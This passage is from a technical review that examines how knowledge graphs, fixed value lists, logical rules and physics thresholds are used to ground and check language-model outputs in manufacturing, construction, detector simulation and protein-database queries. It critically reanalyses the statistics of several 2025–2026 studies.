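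A revised version, which Hoang's website lists as a 2026 article in the *International Journal of Production Economics*, includes a worked example of retrieval. A user asks which parameters to consider when drilling a hole in common aluminium stock. ARKNESS finds the triple "aluminum CAN_BE drilled". The triple is of little use, but the passage attached to it gives a recommended cutting speed of 300 surface feet per minute (SFM), the speed at which the cutting edge moves over the metal. The model repeats that figure in its answer.

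The useful number is therefore in the attached text, and the graph mainly indexes sentences. The system has no numeric bounds for checking the values in those sentences. Another passage in the same illustration gives a feed rate of 500 inches per revolution for polycarbonate, which would move the tool nearly 13 metres per turn. A bound on feed rates would reject this value, but ARKNESS would pass it to the model if the question were about polycarbonate.

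### How ARKNESS chooses its facts

ARKNESS does not match entities first. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software compares the vector q of the question with the vector t of each triple:

cos(q, t) = (q · t) ÷ (length of q × length of t)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the revised version, Hoang and colleagues compare the question with the triple and its passage together (v), and again with the passage alone (u):

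score = cos(q, v) + 0.5 × cos(q, u)

Suppose the triple about drilling aluminium gets 0.6 and 0.8, while one about countersinking brass gets 0.5 and 0.4. Adding 0.5 times the second number to the first gives scores of 1.0 and 0.7, so the drilling triple ranks higher. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same formula with an adjustable weight in place of 0.5.

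The 2025 version then kept a fixed number of triples, usually ten. The revised version first narrows the graph to the most similar fifth, about 865 triples, and keeps those that score at least half a standard deviation above the average, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 50. It then follows shared entities to neighbouring triples, adding up to ten for each one.

Hoang and colleagues say this adapts the amount of context to the question, but with their example settings it would seldom do so. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 267 of the 865 triples (31%) would pass the threshold, and the maximum of 50 would apply. The number supplied would fall below 50 only if fewer than 6% passed. The new method did better than supplying a fixed ten triples for every model they tested, but perhaps only because it supplied more facts.

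### What the ARKNESS tests measured

The 2025 abstract reports a test on 155 "industry-curated" questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the same documents it had used to build the graph. The paper lists 65 multiple-choice and 104 open-ended questions about the documents' content, plus 45 of each type about machining values. These add up to 259, or 155 without the 104 open-ended content questions.

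According to the abstract, Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, gained 25 percentage points in multiple-choice accuracy. In the results section, however, the model with that gain is Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which rose from 33.3% to 58.3% on the machining questions. Llama rose by 21.6 points, from 36.7% to 58.3%. The abstract also reports that Llama with the graph matched GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored 66.7% on these questions without any graph. On the content questions, the two models both already scored 93.3% before retrieval.

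With 45 questions, the 95% margin of error on a gain of this size is about 20 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. A paired analysis might narrow it. In another experiment, Hoang and colleagues averaged ten runs and found a gain of 15.1% for Flash-Lite with the full graph. The graph probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

The abstract claims that "numeric hallucinations" fell by 22 percentage points, but Hoang and colleagues never define the term or publish a count of such errors. The figure is close to Llama's gains of 21.6 points in accuracy and 22.4 in F1 score, so it may be one of those gains relabelled. Choosing the wrong answer from four printed options is also a poor measure of hallucination, because the model did not invent the number. The revised abstract omits the figure.

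The revised test has 280 distinct questions, including 72 multiple-choice questions on machining, and reports smaller gains.

| Model | Machining accuracy without graph | With graph | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 94.4% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.5% | 88.9% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | 88.9% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 77.8% | 94.4% | 16.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.1% | 84.2% | 13.1 |
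| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.4% | 77.5% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 71.1% | 5.3 |

Their developers have since replaced all seven models. Newer models may give more of these values correctly without a graph, in which case adding one would help less.

Llama 3.2 3B now scores 71.4% without the graph, almost twice its earlier 36.7%. Hoang and colleagues do not explain the jump, but the new questions may be easier to guess. A sample question asks for the diameter of a No. 91 drill and the speed for drilling aluminium. Two of the four options give the correct diameter of 0.0083 inches, and no other diameter appears twice. Guessing between the two options with the repeated diameter would give an even chance of being right without knowing either value.

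The revised abstract still says that small models can match or surpass much larger cloud models. On machining questions, Qwen with the graph does slightly better than GPT-4o without it. Both Llama models with the graph score below all four cloud models without it. When all the models have the graph, every cloud model does better than Qwen.

Hoang and colleagues also estimate the savings from the largest gain, 16.6 points. They calculate 166 fewer wrong recommendations per 1,000 planning decisions, which would save $74,700 if each error costs $450, as they assume. The estimate uses the best result among seven models and treats real planning decisions as if they were GPT-4o's multiple-choice questions. The same calculation for Llama 3.2 3B gives 61 fewer errors and $27,450 in savings.

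The clearest evidence that retrieval works comes from individual open-ended answers in the 2025 version. A No. 82 drill is 0.0125 inches across. Without the graph, Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.082 inches, Llama 3.2 3B 0.820 and GPT-4o mini 0.4130. GPT-4o came closest with 0.0120. With the graph, all seven models gave 0.0125. Drill diameters are arbitrary table values that a model must have memorized to answer correctly without the graph, so looking them up is an obvious remedy.

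Other examples are less convincing. For drilling 4140 steel, the reference answer is 90 surface feet per minute. Without the graph, GPT-4o suggested 70 to 100 for annealed steel and high-speed steel drills; with the graph, it said 90. Hoang and colleagues count this as an improvement, although the first answer includes the reference value and gives the conditions under which it applies. For milling brass, the reference is 0.004 inches per revolution, but most models without the graph answered in inches per tooth. A four-tooth cutter that advances 0.004 inches per revolution takes only 0.001 inches per tooth, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

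The reported gain of up to 8.1 times on open-ended machining questions is in ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. Copying the reference's wording therefore raises the score. If a model wrote "900 SFM" in a sentence about 4140 steel that was otherwise identical to the reference, 13 of its 14 words would match, and the answer would score about 93% even though its number was wrong by a factor of ten.

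### Retrieval and fine-tuning on Japanese river standards

Yasuno (2026), in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, compared using a graph for retrieval with using it to generate training questions. The study covered Japan's River and Sediment Control Technical Standards, a multivolume government document on levees, dams, landslide defences and sabo dams, which control sediment in mountain streams.

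Yasuno built the graph by hand, with 200 nodes (entities) and 268 relations. The nodes include 141 standards, chapters, sections and items. The other 59 cover engineering: 20 types of facility, 8 hazards, 22 technical concepts, 5 types of requirement and 4 processes. The 11 relation types include REQUIRES, MITIGATES and PRECEDES, so this graph is properly typed, unlike that of ARKNESS. None of the relation types is for numeric bounds, so the graph can record that a sabo dam requires a stability calculation, but its schema has no place for the safety factor the calculation must reach.

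Three systems answered the same 100 questions. The first was GPT-OSS Swallow 20B alone, a model with 20 billion parameters adapted to Japanese. The second added graph retrieval to the same model. Software extracted keywords from the question and ran five searches. One searched the text of all nodes, and the other four covered facilities, hazards, the order of maintenance steps and comparisons between facilities. If these found fewer than 25 records, the software searched again more broadly. It then ranked the records, kept the top 80% and cut the text off at 2,000 characters.

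The third system used Swallow 8B, a smaller model based on the older Llama 3. The 20-billion-parameter model wrote up to three question-answer pairs for each of the 268 relations, and 715 pairs remained after failures and near-duplicates were removed. Yasuno fine-tuned Swallow 8B on these pairs with QLoRA, a method that freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains a small set of added parameters. This took 28.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The fine-tuned model needs no graph when it answers.

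Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded each answer from 0 to 3.

| System | Average score | Answers scoring 3 | Answers scoring 0 or 1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B model alone | 2.29 | 60% | 28% | 42.2 s |
| 20B model with graph retrieval | 2.62 | 77% | 13% | 31.1 s |
| Fine-tuned 8B model | 2.92 | 92% | 0% | 14.2 s |

The comparison between the first two rows is fair because only the retrieved text differs. The gain of 0.33 has a margin of error of about 0.24, calculated from the published score distributions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. But not all of the gain comes from correcting false statements. On three questions, the plain model repeated a short phrase hundreds of times and scored 0, while the version with retrieval scored 3 on each. Those questions account for 9 of the 33 points between the two totals, and a better setting to prevent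 repetition might have recovered those points without a graph.

### Why the fine-tuned model's lead is hard to interpret

Yasuno concludes that fine-tuning a small model works better here than giving a large one graph facts. However, the second and third rows of the table differ in model size, model family, training, settings and access to the graph. The paper gives no score for the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved it. Yasuno also did not fine-tune the larger model or combine fine-tuning with retrieval, though the paper names that combination as the next experiment.

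Another difficulty is that, as Yasuno defines the scoring, the judge receives only the question and the answer, without a reference answer. The judge comes from outside the Swallow family, which avoids the risk that a model favours its own writing. But it is an older 14-billion-parameter model, and it has to rely on whatever it learned in training about Japanese river regulations. The top score goes to answers that are accurate and specific and correctly cite standards, chapter numbers or technical concepts. If the judge's training didn't cover the chapters, it could give full marks to a confident citation of the wrong one.

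The training data may have taught the smaller model to write this way. Half of the 715 pairs come from relations that link a document to its chapters, sections and items. Adding the relations that locate a facility or concept in the document brings the share to 70%. The fine-tuned answers are also shorter, averaging 284 characters against 2,452 for the large model with retrieval, so they contain fewer statements that could be wrong. Short answers may help an engineer in the field, but a higher score for a short answer does not show that the model has more knowledge.

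Yasuno wrote the test questions separately and excluded any that shared too many pairs of adjacent characters with a training question. This removes near-copies but can miss reworded training questions. The graph is also very small for standards that run to hundreds of pages. If a model gets full marks on 92 of 100 questions after training on 268 relations, either it had already learned much of the material or the questions and the judge required little detail. Engineers who know the standards would have to grade the answers to settle this.

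Neither Yasuno nor Hoang and colleagues tested ordinary text retrieval, in which software finds relevant paragraphs without a graph and puts them in the prompt. ARKNESS relies so heavily on the passages attached to its triples that a plain search of the documents might work as well. The two studies support giving a model relevant facts, but they do not show that a graph is the best way to find them.

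### When the added facts do not help

On three of Yasuno's questions, the large model scored 3 each time on its own but 2, 1 and 1 with retrieval. The questions were about dam sedimentation, average rainfall over a river basin and the classification of landslide activity, and each had a single correct numerical answer. The fine-tuned model scored 2 on all three, and Yasuno suggests this is because the larger model is better at memorising precise numbers. That cannot explain the lower scores with retrieval, which used the same large model. More likely, the retrieved text lacked the number and led the model away from the answer it gave on its own.

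Retrieval lowered the score from 1 to 0 on a question about emergency inspections of sabo dams, where the model received only loosely related text and went off topic. On planning questions, the average score fell from 2.75 to 2.62, which Yasuno attributes to irrelevant chapter entries. That category has eight questions, so the drop amounts to one point in total. The 2,000-character limit also sometimes cut off the most specific clause, so the model never received the right fact even though the software had found it.

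In these cases the model had poor or incomplete facts, but the ARKNESS results suggest that models can also fail to use good ones. ARKNESS selects facts the same way whichever model will answer, so every model should receive the same facts for a given question. In the revised test, the graph removed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's errors on machining questions but only about a fifth of Llama 3.2 3B's. Facts missing from the graph were missing for both models, so some of the gap probably reflects how well each model used the facts it received. This evidence is indirect, because the two models may have been wrong about different questions without the graph.

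Extra context also hurt results in the 2025 tests. Flash-Lite's F1 score on content questions fell from 0.888 to 0.688 with the graph, and GPT-4o mini lost accuracy when the software added triples one link away. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the added text was redundant or confused the models. Their prompt also lets the model choose which facts to use, with the instruction that "not all knowledge given" need be used. This is sensible when many of the retrieved triples are irrelevant, but it also allows the model to ignore the one it needs for the answer.

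A direct test would record whether the prompt contained the deciding fact, then count wrong answers separately with and without it. Errors made without the fact call for a better graph or better retrieval, while errors made with it call for a different model, a different prompt or a check on the answer.

Developers can also leave the model less to decide. A conference talk on industrial inspection criteria, KGC's *Grounding LLMs in Domain Knowledge* (2026), describes a system that uses patterns in the graph to insert structured information instead of generating open-ended text. The abstract reports far fewer hallucinations but gives no figures. If a user asks for the diameter of a No. 82 drill, software could go further by copying 0.0125 inches from the table into the answer and using the language model only to identify which drill the user meant.

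## Checking what engineering agents produce: tool calls, safety rules and simulations

Engineers also use language models as agents that act through other software. An agent might query a factory database, write a safety rule or set up a simulation. It does this by filling in named fields, which are easier to check than prose.

Suppose a quality engineer asks an agent for last month's defects at a bonding station. The agent writes a tool call (a request to another program) with the fields "station: S4" and "days: 30". The first field gives an entity, the second gives a quantity with its unit, and the choice of tool determines the relation, which here is defects recorded at a station. Software can look these up directly, without the claim extraction that caused many of the errors in checking prose.

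Someone still has to record which values each field may take. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 721,320 fields in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 7.5% of the fields had a list of permitted values, and only 15.2% had any list, format or numeric limit that software could enforce.

### The station that did not exist

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes what can happen without such a list. Chethan, an engineer at Siemens, was developing an agent for factory data and asked it about defect trends at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4, so the query returned nothing. The agent took the empty result to mean there had been no failures and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

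To measure how often this happens, Chethan simulated factories in six industries: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, automotive, electronics, food and beverages, and warehousing. Each factory has a file of 700 to 770 lines that links its stations to equipment, products, failure codes and staff certificates. Chethan calls these files ontologies, but they have no logical axioms and work more like small knowledge graphs.

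Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, received 12 questions about each factory, one for each analysis tool, for a total of 72 tool calls per run. It went through the questions twice, once with identifier fields that accepted any text and once with fields that accepted only values from the factory's file.

| Identifier fields accept | Invented identifiers | Empty results | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
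| Any text | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |
| Values from the file | 0 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

The first row adds up to 72 only if the invented identifiers and the empty results came from different calls. But Chethan also writes that 27 of the 31 invented identifiers caused the empty results and the other four caused database errors, which would leave 27 calls with no reported outcome. If the two groups are separate, wrong identifiers probably caused the empty results too, since the same questions all returned data once the lists were in place. The model would then have got the identifier wrong in 58 of the 72 calls, or 81%.

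Of the 14 correct results, 11 came from tools that needed no identifier, Chethan reports in a companion paper, *Template-as-Ontology* (2026). In the other three, the model reused an identifier from earlier in the conversation, as Chethan had not cleared the conversation history between factories. The model therefore never worked out a correct identifier for itself.

The model had little way of knowing that the bonding station was "S4", because neither the question nor the tool's description connected the two. A new employee with the same information would not have known either, but a sensible one would have asked. Most of the invented names were reasonable guesses. Of the 31, 18 were readable synonyms such as "CNC-Bay-1" for S1, nine were generic names such as "Line-1", and four were near misses, such as the failure code BOND-VOID-002 where the file has BND-VOID-001. The 43% measures how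 often one model guesses when it has no way of knowing the answer, and Chethan warns against generalising it to other models.

### Why a fixed list guarantees 0%

Before running a tool call, the software checks whether the call's identifier is in the factory's file. If it isn't, the software rejects the call and returns the valid options. For example, an agent that sends "BOND-1" gets back S1 to S6 and can resubmit the call with S4.

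An invented identifier is by definition not in V, so it cannot reach the database, no matter how badly a model fills in the field. The fall from 43% to 0% therefore confirms that the software works as designed, and the rate would be 0% for any number of questions.

The validator, rather than the model, guarantees that calls use only permitted values. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models that had received a list of these values still used others in 3 of 395 calls, which would have gone through without a validator.

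Those experiments used live commercial services and twelve models, so they are a useful check on Chethan's simulation. One service for finding people described its "department" field with a single example, "executive". All 88 attempts to use the field for other departments failed silently: the service returned no results and no error message. When Li and colleagues added the full list to the field's definition, none of 89 attempts failed this way. (They are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, which they disclose.)

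They also tested writing the permitted values into the field's description as ordinary text, an option that Chethan left out. On two other fields described this way, the models failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model the valid values, and enforcement deals with the remaining cases.

Agents rarely recovered from an empty result by themselves. Of the 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the agent had tried another value in only 11, and none of those attempts worked. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that nothing existed, as in the BOND-1 case, and in 12% it made up a figure.

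### A valid identifier for the wrong station

If the agent had entered S5, the station for non-destructive testing, the call would have passed the check against the list, and the user would have received real, plausible data about the wrong part of the line. A model that picked at random from six stations would never invent an identifier, but it would be wrong five times out of six.

Chethan's model avoided this mistake, but the test was easy. The questions named the stations plainly, and five of the six factories had only six stations. A real plant may have hundreds or thousands of pieces of equipment, several of which could fit the same description.

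Other studies have recorded valid but wrong values. *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of calls to biomedical databases, includes a case where a model chose the search program "blastp" instead of "tblastn". Both exist, but blastp compares proteins with proteins, while tblastn compares a protein with translated DNA. Li and colleagues found a car-sales service whose description listed the conditions "used or new" but left out a code it also accepted, for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models entered "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible but wrong results. Adding the missing code removed the error, so an incomplete list can lead a model to choose the nearest wrong value.

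In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) can detect such mistakes in a simulated company by comparing the databases after each task with the state the task should have produced. That reference state is not available outside a benchmark.

A checker can catch some of these errors by using links between entities. Chethan's file assigns each failure code to a station, so a checker could reject a call that combined S5 with a bonding defect, even though each value is valid on its own. This check doesn't work on a call that names only a station, because there is no failure code to compare with it.

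The list can also be wrong. When Chethan switched the software from the aerospace factory to the pharmaceutical one, a stored copy of the old list stayed in use, and the software rejected three valid failure codes. That copy was in effect a second file, whereas *Template-as-Ontology* argues that the simulator and the tools cannot become inconsistent because both read the same file. In another bug, a mapping ran in the wrong direction and one station's quality data appeared under another station, which no test of the identifiers would have revealed.

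### One sensor with three names

An entity can also have several valid names. Chethan gives the example of a temperature sensor on a soldering line. Process engineers call it TT-4201, the program that controls the machine uses the address %IW64, and the production-management system calls it ReflowZone4. An agent asked whether the station is running within its limits may treat the three names as separate sensors.

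To solve this, the graph needs a link from each of the three names to the same entity. A list of permitted names is not enough, because all three belong on it. With the links, a checker can compare a temperature recorded under TT-4201 with a numeric bound stored under ReflowZone4. Without them, it would find no bound for TT-4201 and return "unknown", even though the graph contains the bound under another name.

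The same identifier can also refer to different stations. S4 is the bonding station in Chethan's aerospace factory and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical one, and two plants owned by the same company could easily number their stations the same way. An identifier therefore has to be stored with its site.

The simulated factories produced no streams of sensor readings, so the 72 tool calls did not test the example. Someone would also have to build the mapping. Chethan suggests importing names from the control systems of modern machines, but acknowledges that in an old factory with undocumented names, working out what each name refers to can be harder than enforcing the mapping afterwards.

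### From a valve fault to a safety rule

A tool call contains a few values, but an agent can also write rules that connect them. In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) generated safety rules for a small process plant that mixes liquids in one set of tanks and bottles them from another. Engineers normally write such rules by hand as a cause-and-effect table, which states what the plant should do when a given fault occurs.

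One fault in their work is an inlet valve that opens only partly, so that a tank takes longer to fill. To build a row of the table, a database query starts from a safety action, such as an alarm, and follows the typed relations around it:

1. A "mitigates" link leads from the alarm to the fault, "partially open".
2. Another link identifies the affected equipment, the inlet valve.
3. A symptom link leads from the fault to "increased filling time".
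4. A cause link connects the fault to whatever produced it, perhaps a sticking actuator.
5. A mode link gives the phase of operation in which the fault occurs, perhaps filling.

The sticking actuator and the filling mode are invented here to complete the example. A language model then turns the row into an explanation for the plant's operators and a rule in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which expresses "if–then" statements about entities in an ontology. Vyas and colleagues do not print a complete rule, but one for this row might look like this in ordinary notation:

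InletValve(v) and hasFault(v, PartiallyOpen) and inMode(v, Filling) → hasAction(v, RaiseAlarm)

The rule's condition is a valve fault, but the plant's instruments measure the symptom, a longer filling time. A clogged pipe or a weak pump, both fault types in the graph, could also slow filling, so another program or a person has to diagnose the valve before the rule applies. If the condition were a longer filling time instead, the rule could raise a valve alarm for a clogged pipe.

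It also contains no number. The prompt sensibly forbids the language model to invent thresholds, but the table has no column for them, so an engineer would still have to decide how many extra seconds of filling count as a fault.

### What the rule checks established

The query produced 15 rows covering eight faults, eight pieces of equipment and six actions. Vyas and colleagues report that every generated rule had valid syntax and mentioned only entities in the ontology. They found no contradictory commands, redundant rules or rules that could never apply. They also judged the explanations for operators to be accurate, though they give no scores.

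These checks cover only the form of the rules and their consistency with one another, so they could miss a rule that linked the valve fault to the wrong tank's alarm. Such a rule could have valid syntax, mention only known entities and contradict nothing. Finding the mistake would require comparing each rule with the row it came from. It would be simpler to have ordinary software insert the row's fields into a fixed rule template, so that the language model could not mix them up. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a paper on simulation agents, similarly recommends using deterministic code for construction and checking that don't need a language model.

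Finding no conflicts among 15 rules also does not show how well the checks detect conflicts. Vyas and colleagues could have measured this by planting some contradictory rules and counting how many the software caught.

They describe fault coverage as complete, but this refers only to faults in the graph. The query starts from safety actions, so a fault with no action would produce no row and no warning. A separate query for faults without a "mitigates" link would find these, but not faults that nobody entered in the graph.

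The case study shows that the pipeline can produce a table, explanations and rules from one graph. Vyas and colleagues did not run the rules, test them in a simulation of the plant as it changes over time or load them into a control system. They leave these steps to future work. They had a simulation model of normal and faulty operation, so a next step would be to simulate the partly open valve and check whether the alarm sounds in time.

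*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites a study of control software written by language models. In that study, a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker, which searches a program's possible states for violations, raised the success rate from 47% to 72%.

### GRACE: comparing simulations with textbook physics

Agents that run simulations need checks on results that nobody knows in advance. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) presents an agent that designs particle detectors. The agent reads a request or a published paper, builds a simplified simulation of the detector, runs it and proposes improvements.

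GRACE's knowledge graph holds textbook physics, such as how much light a material emits, how far the light travels and how sensitive the light sensors are. Liquid argon, for example, emits about 40,000 photons for each megaelectronvolt (MeV) of energy that a particle deposits in it. The graph excludes the results of real experiments so that the agent cannot look up the answer.

A verifier compares the simulation's output with this graph in four ways:

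- **Consistency:** the amount of light should be proportional to the energy deposited, and the sensors cannot detect more photons than the material emitted.
- **Physical bounds:** the energy measurement cannot be more precise than the statistics allow, and the share of the surface covered by sensors must be geometrically possible.
- **Distributions:** the energy deposits and the timing of the light should follow the expected curves.
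- **Anomalies:** the verifier flags results far from what physics predicts, such as a light yield that differs from the prediction by more than a factor of two.

The last check is a plausibility threshold. If the predicted yield is Y, the verifier accepts anything from Y/2 to 2Y. A result outside those limits may still be right, but somebody should look at it.

### What the verifier caught

Hill and Ryoo don't say how often the verifier raised a flag, and they give no example of a result it rejected. They tested GRACE on four design tasks and report that three finished without replanning. In the fourth, the agent had to generate the detector's geometry several times, but they don't attribute this to the verifier. Several of the published results look as if the verifier should have flagged them.

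The clearest case is a simulation of DarkSide-50, a detector built to search for dark matter. The agent increased the number of light sensors from 75 to 100, and the yield for 5 MeV events rose by 204.62%, to 4,491 photoelectrons (units of detected light) per MeV. The average yield with 75 sensors was 1,474. A third more sensors should detect roughly a third more light, which would give a yield of about 1,966. Allowing a factor of two either way gives a range of 983 to 3,932, so 4,491 is too high.

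The result also seems to fail the consistency check. The gains were much smaller at lower energies, so light was no longer proportional to energy. Hill and Ryoo write that 75 sensors collected three times as much light as a 50-sensor design, and 100 sensors four times as much. Those figures imply a gain of a third between 75 and 100 sensors, not a tripling. Hill and Ryoo suggest that the added sensors may have recovered light lost at the edges of the detector, and they treat the increase as consistent with the real experiment's decision to cover more of its surface with sensors.

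Another task was to design a detector that identifies muons, particles that pass through thick iron. In one design, muons deposited 62.29 MeV in the detector at a beam energy of 5 GeV and 622.90 MeV at 50 GeV. Hill and Ryoo call this expected, but by the rule they quote, muons lose energy at a nearly constant rate per unit of material. The muons crossed the same thickness of iron each time, so the deposit should have risen only slightly, not tenfold. Hill and Ryoo describe the graph's contents only for detectors that use light, so it may have had no entry about muons in iron, in which case the right verdict would have been "unknown".

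In the same task, a cylindrical design recorded about a hundred times less energy than the other two. Hill and Ryoo recognise this as a sign of a geometry problem, and say GRACE can note anomalies but does not yet run further simulations to explain them. *AutoMOOSE* (2026), an agent for simulating materials, goes further by pairing each failed physics test with a likely cause, which can guide a repair.

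The remaining task involved ProtoDUNE, a prototype neutrino detector. The simulation gave a detection efficiency of exactly 100% at every energy. This is within the physical bound, but Hill and Ryoo point out that real detectors lose some light and that the simulation left out several causes of this loss. The agent also predicted that using 100 sensors instead of 75 would raise the light yield from 652.6 to 870.1 photoelectrons per MeV. The second figure is 652.6 × 100/75. The agent never simulated the new design, and a check that light yield rises in proportion to the number of sensors would always approve this prediction.

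The discrepancies with the real detectors are larger. Hill and Ryoo cite a measured yield of 1.9 photoelectrons per MeV for ProtoDUNE. The simulated yield is more than 300 times higher, although the real detector collected light with different devices. DarkSide-50 measured about 8,000 photoelectrons per MeV with 38 sensors, while the simulation gave 1,479 with almost twice as many. Withholding the measured results stopped the agent from copying them, but it also prevented the comparison that would have revealed these discrepancies. Hill and Ryoo could have withheld the measurements from the agent during the design and given them to the verifier at the end.

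A better way to test a verifier is to use simulations with known errors. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for MOOSE, a simulation framework in which each component of the input adds a known term to the equations. The paper's verifier reads the equations from the input and compares them with the intended ones before anything runs. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes that altered the physics (98%) and accepted none of the other 27. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. However, the check relies on the intended equations being right. When a model had misread the request and the verifier used that reading as its reference, the feedback could carry the mistake into the code.

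### The errors each check lets through

The three kinds of check fail in different ways. The entry for the logical rule in the last column of this table reuses the helium example from the first section.

| Check | Error it stops | Error it lets through | Correct output it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | "BOND-1", which does not exist | S5 in a question about bonding | A new station missing from an old list |
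| Logical rule | Commands to open and close one valve at the same time | An alarm for the wrong tank | Direct-current welding of aluminium under helium, if the rule omits the gas |
| Factor-of-two threshold | A yield of 4,491 where physics predicts 1,966 | A yield of 3,800 for the same prediction | A design that really does triple the light |

A fixed list suits identifiers because somebody can write down all the valid ones. It removes every identifier that isn't on the list, but no other kind of error. A logical rule can test how values fit together, but it needs true premises and the right conditions. A threshold can assess a result that nobody has listed or written a rule for, but it accepts every error smaller than its margin.

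Errors too small to fail a check can also build up. If three successive steps of a calculation each give a result 1.8 times too high, each passes a factor-of-two check, but the final figure is almost six times too high, so it needs its own check. A narrower margin would catch more mistakes, but it is justified only if the prediction is accurate enough. If the textbook estimate could be wrong by 50%, a margin of 20% would flag many correct simulations.

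The order of the checks also matters. A rule about S4 does not apply to "BOND-1", so an invented station could pass every rule in the graph because none of them covers it. Testing the identifier against the list first prevents this.

A request for S5 instead of S4 could still pass all three checks, because S5 exists, the request breaks no rule and the defect rate may be plausible. Only the engineer who asked the question knows which station it was about. An agent that heads its answer "Defects at S5, non-destructive testing, last 30 days" at least gives the engineer a chance to notice the mistake.

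## Measuring the checker's own errors: ontologies tested on UniProt

A check that rejects correct output can do harm, especially if a model then "repairs" a right answer. Few of the studies described so far measured how often this happens. It is easier to measure for database queries, because software can run a correct query and compare its results with those of the model's query. In October 2026 Orzechowski and colleagues did this for checks based on ontologies, two years after researchers reported a large gain in accuracy from one such check.

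### The Ontology-based Query Check

Allemang and Sequeda presented the Ontology-based Query Check in 2024 and tested it on questions about an insurance company's data. A model translates each question into SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs on the web. A SPARQL query is mostly triples with variables for the unknown parts, so software can test it against domain and range axioms.

Suppose a user asks how many policies agent 2 has sold. The ontology contains a relation "sold by agent", whose subject must be a policy and whose object must be an agent. The model gets the direction wrong and writes a query that counts every policy x for which "agent 2, sold by agent, x" is in the graph. The range axiom requires x to be an agent, but the query describes x as a policy, so the software flags the conflict and sends the model an explanation. The model then rewrites the query with subject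 and object swapped. If the repairs keep failing, the system answers "I don't know". Without the check, the reversed query would run normally and return 0, which the user could easily take for the agent's sales.

Allemang and Sequeda reported that accuracy rose to 72% with the check, from 54% in earlier tests without it. Another 8% of the answers were "I don't know", which left 20% wrong. The rise in accuracy is a net figure, so the check could have fixed 18% of the answers and damaged none, or fixed 28% and damaged 10%. Telling these cases apart requires counting the correct queries that the check flags.

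### The UniProt experiment

UniProt is a public database of proteins, published as a knowledge graph. Orzechowski and colleagues used Swiss-Prot, the part that experts have reviewed, and generated 210 test questions from seven templates. A third were simple lookups, and the rest required the model to combine facts, filter them or calculate totals. Each question came with a query that gives the correct answer. The software also ran queries for plausible alternative readings of each question. If a reading changed the answer, the software left the question out unless its wording specified the intended reading.

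Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models each answered every question three times. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the software could check, and 15.5% of those were wrong.

The same software checked these answers with three kinds of ontology:

- The expert-written ontology is the one that UniProt publishes, used without changes.
- The data-derived ontology is a summary of the graph itself. For each property, it lists the classes that appear as subjects and objects, and it accepts any pattern that occurs at least five times.
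- The model-written ontologies are the work of Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same summary and some sample entries. Since the model might remember UniProt's published ontology, it also wrote three versions from a summary with masked names.

The table shows the catch rate, false-alarm rate and precision (the share of flagged answers that were wrong) for the real answers, with several other checks for comparison.

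| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Model-written, masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 34% |
| Model-written, original names, third attempt | 43.4% | 24.3% | 25% |
| Query Check, rules 1 to 6 | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22% |
| Query Check, all eight rules | 87.8% | 90.2% | 15% |
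| Flag any empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81% |
| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31% |

The expert-written ontology flagged wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones. Its precision was 1.6 percentage points higher than that of random flags (95% interval −2.3 to 6.3), so it may have been no better than chance. The data-derived ontology was more selective but missed more than 90% of wrong answers.

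Applied together, the eight rules of the Ontology-based Query Check flagged most answers, whether right or wrong. This shows that the rules can't simply be moved to another graph. It doesn't overturn the result on the insurance data, because that test used a different graph and ontology and because Orzechowski and colleagues had to program the rules from their printed description. The newer validator in *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), which compares the triples in a query with the graph's schema and gives the model a list of incompatibilities, did no better. On UniProt it flagged 5.5% of wrong answers and 6.5% of correct ones.

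### Calculating precision

Precision depends on the catch rate c, the false-alarm rate f and the share of answers that are wrong, w:

precision = w × c ÷ [w × c + (1 − w) × f]

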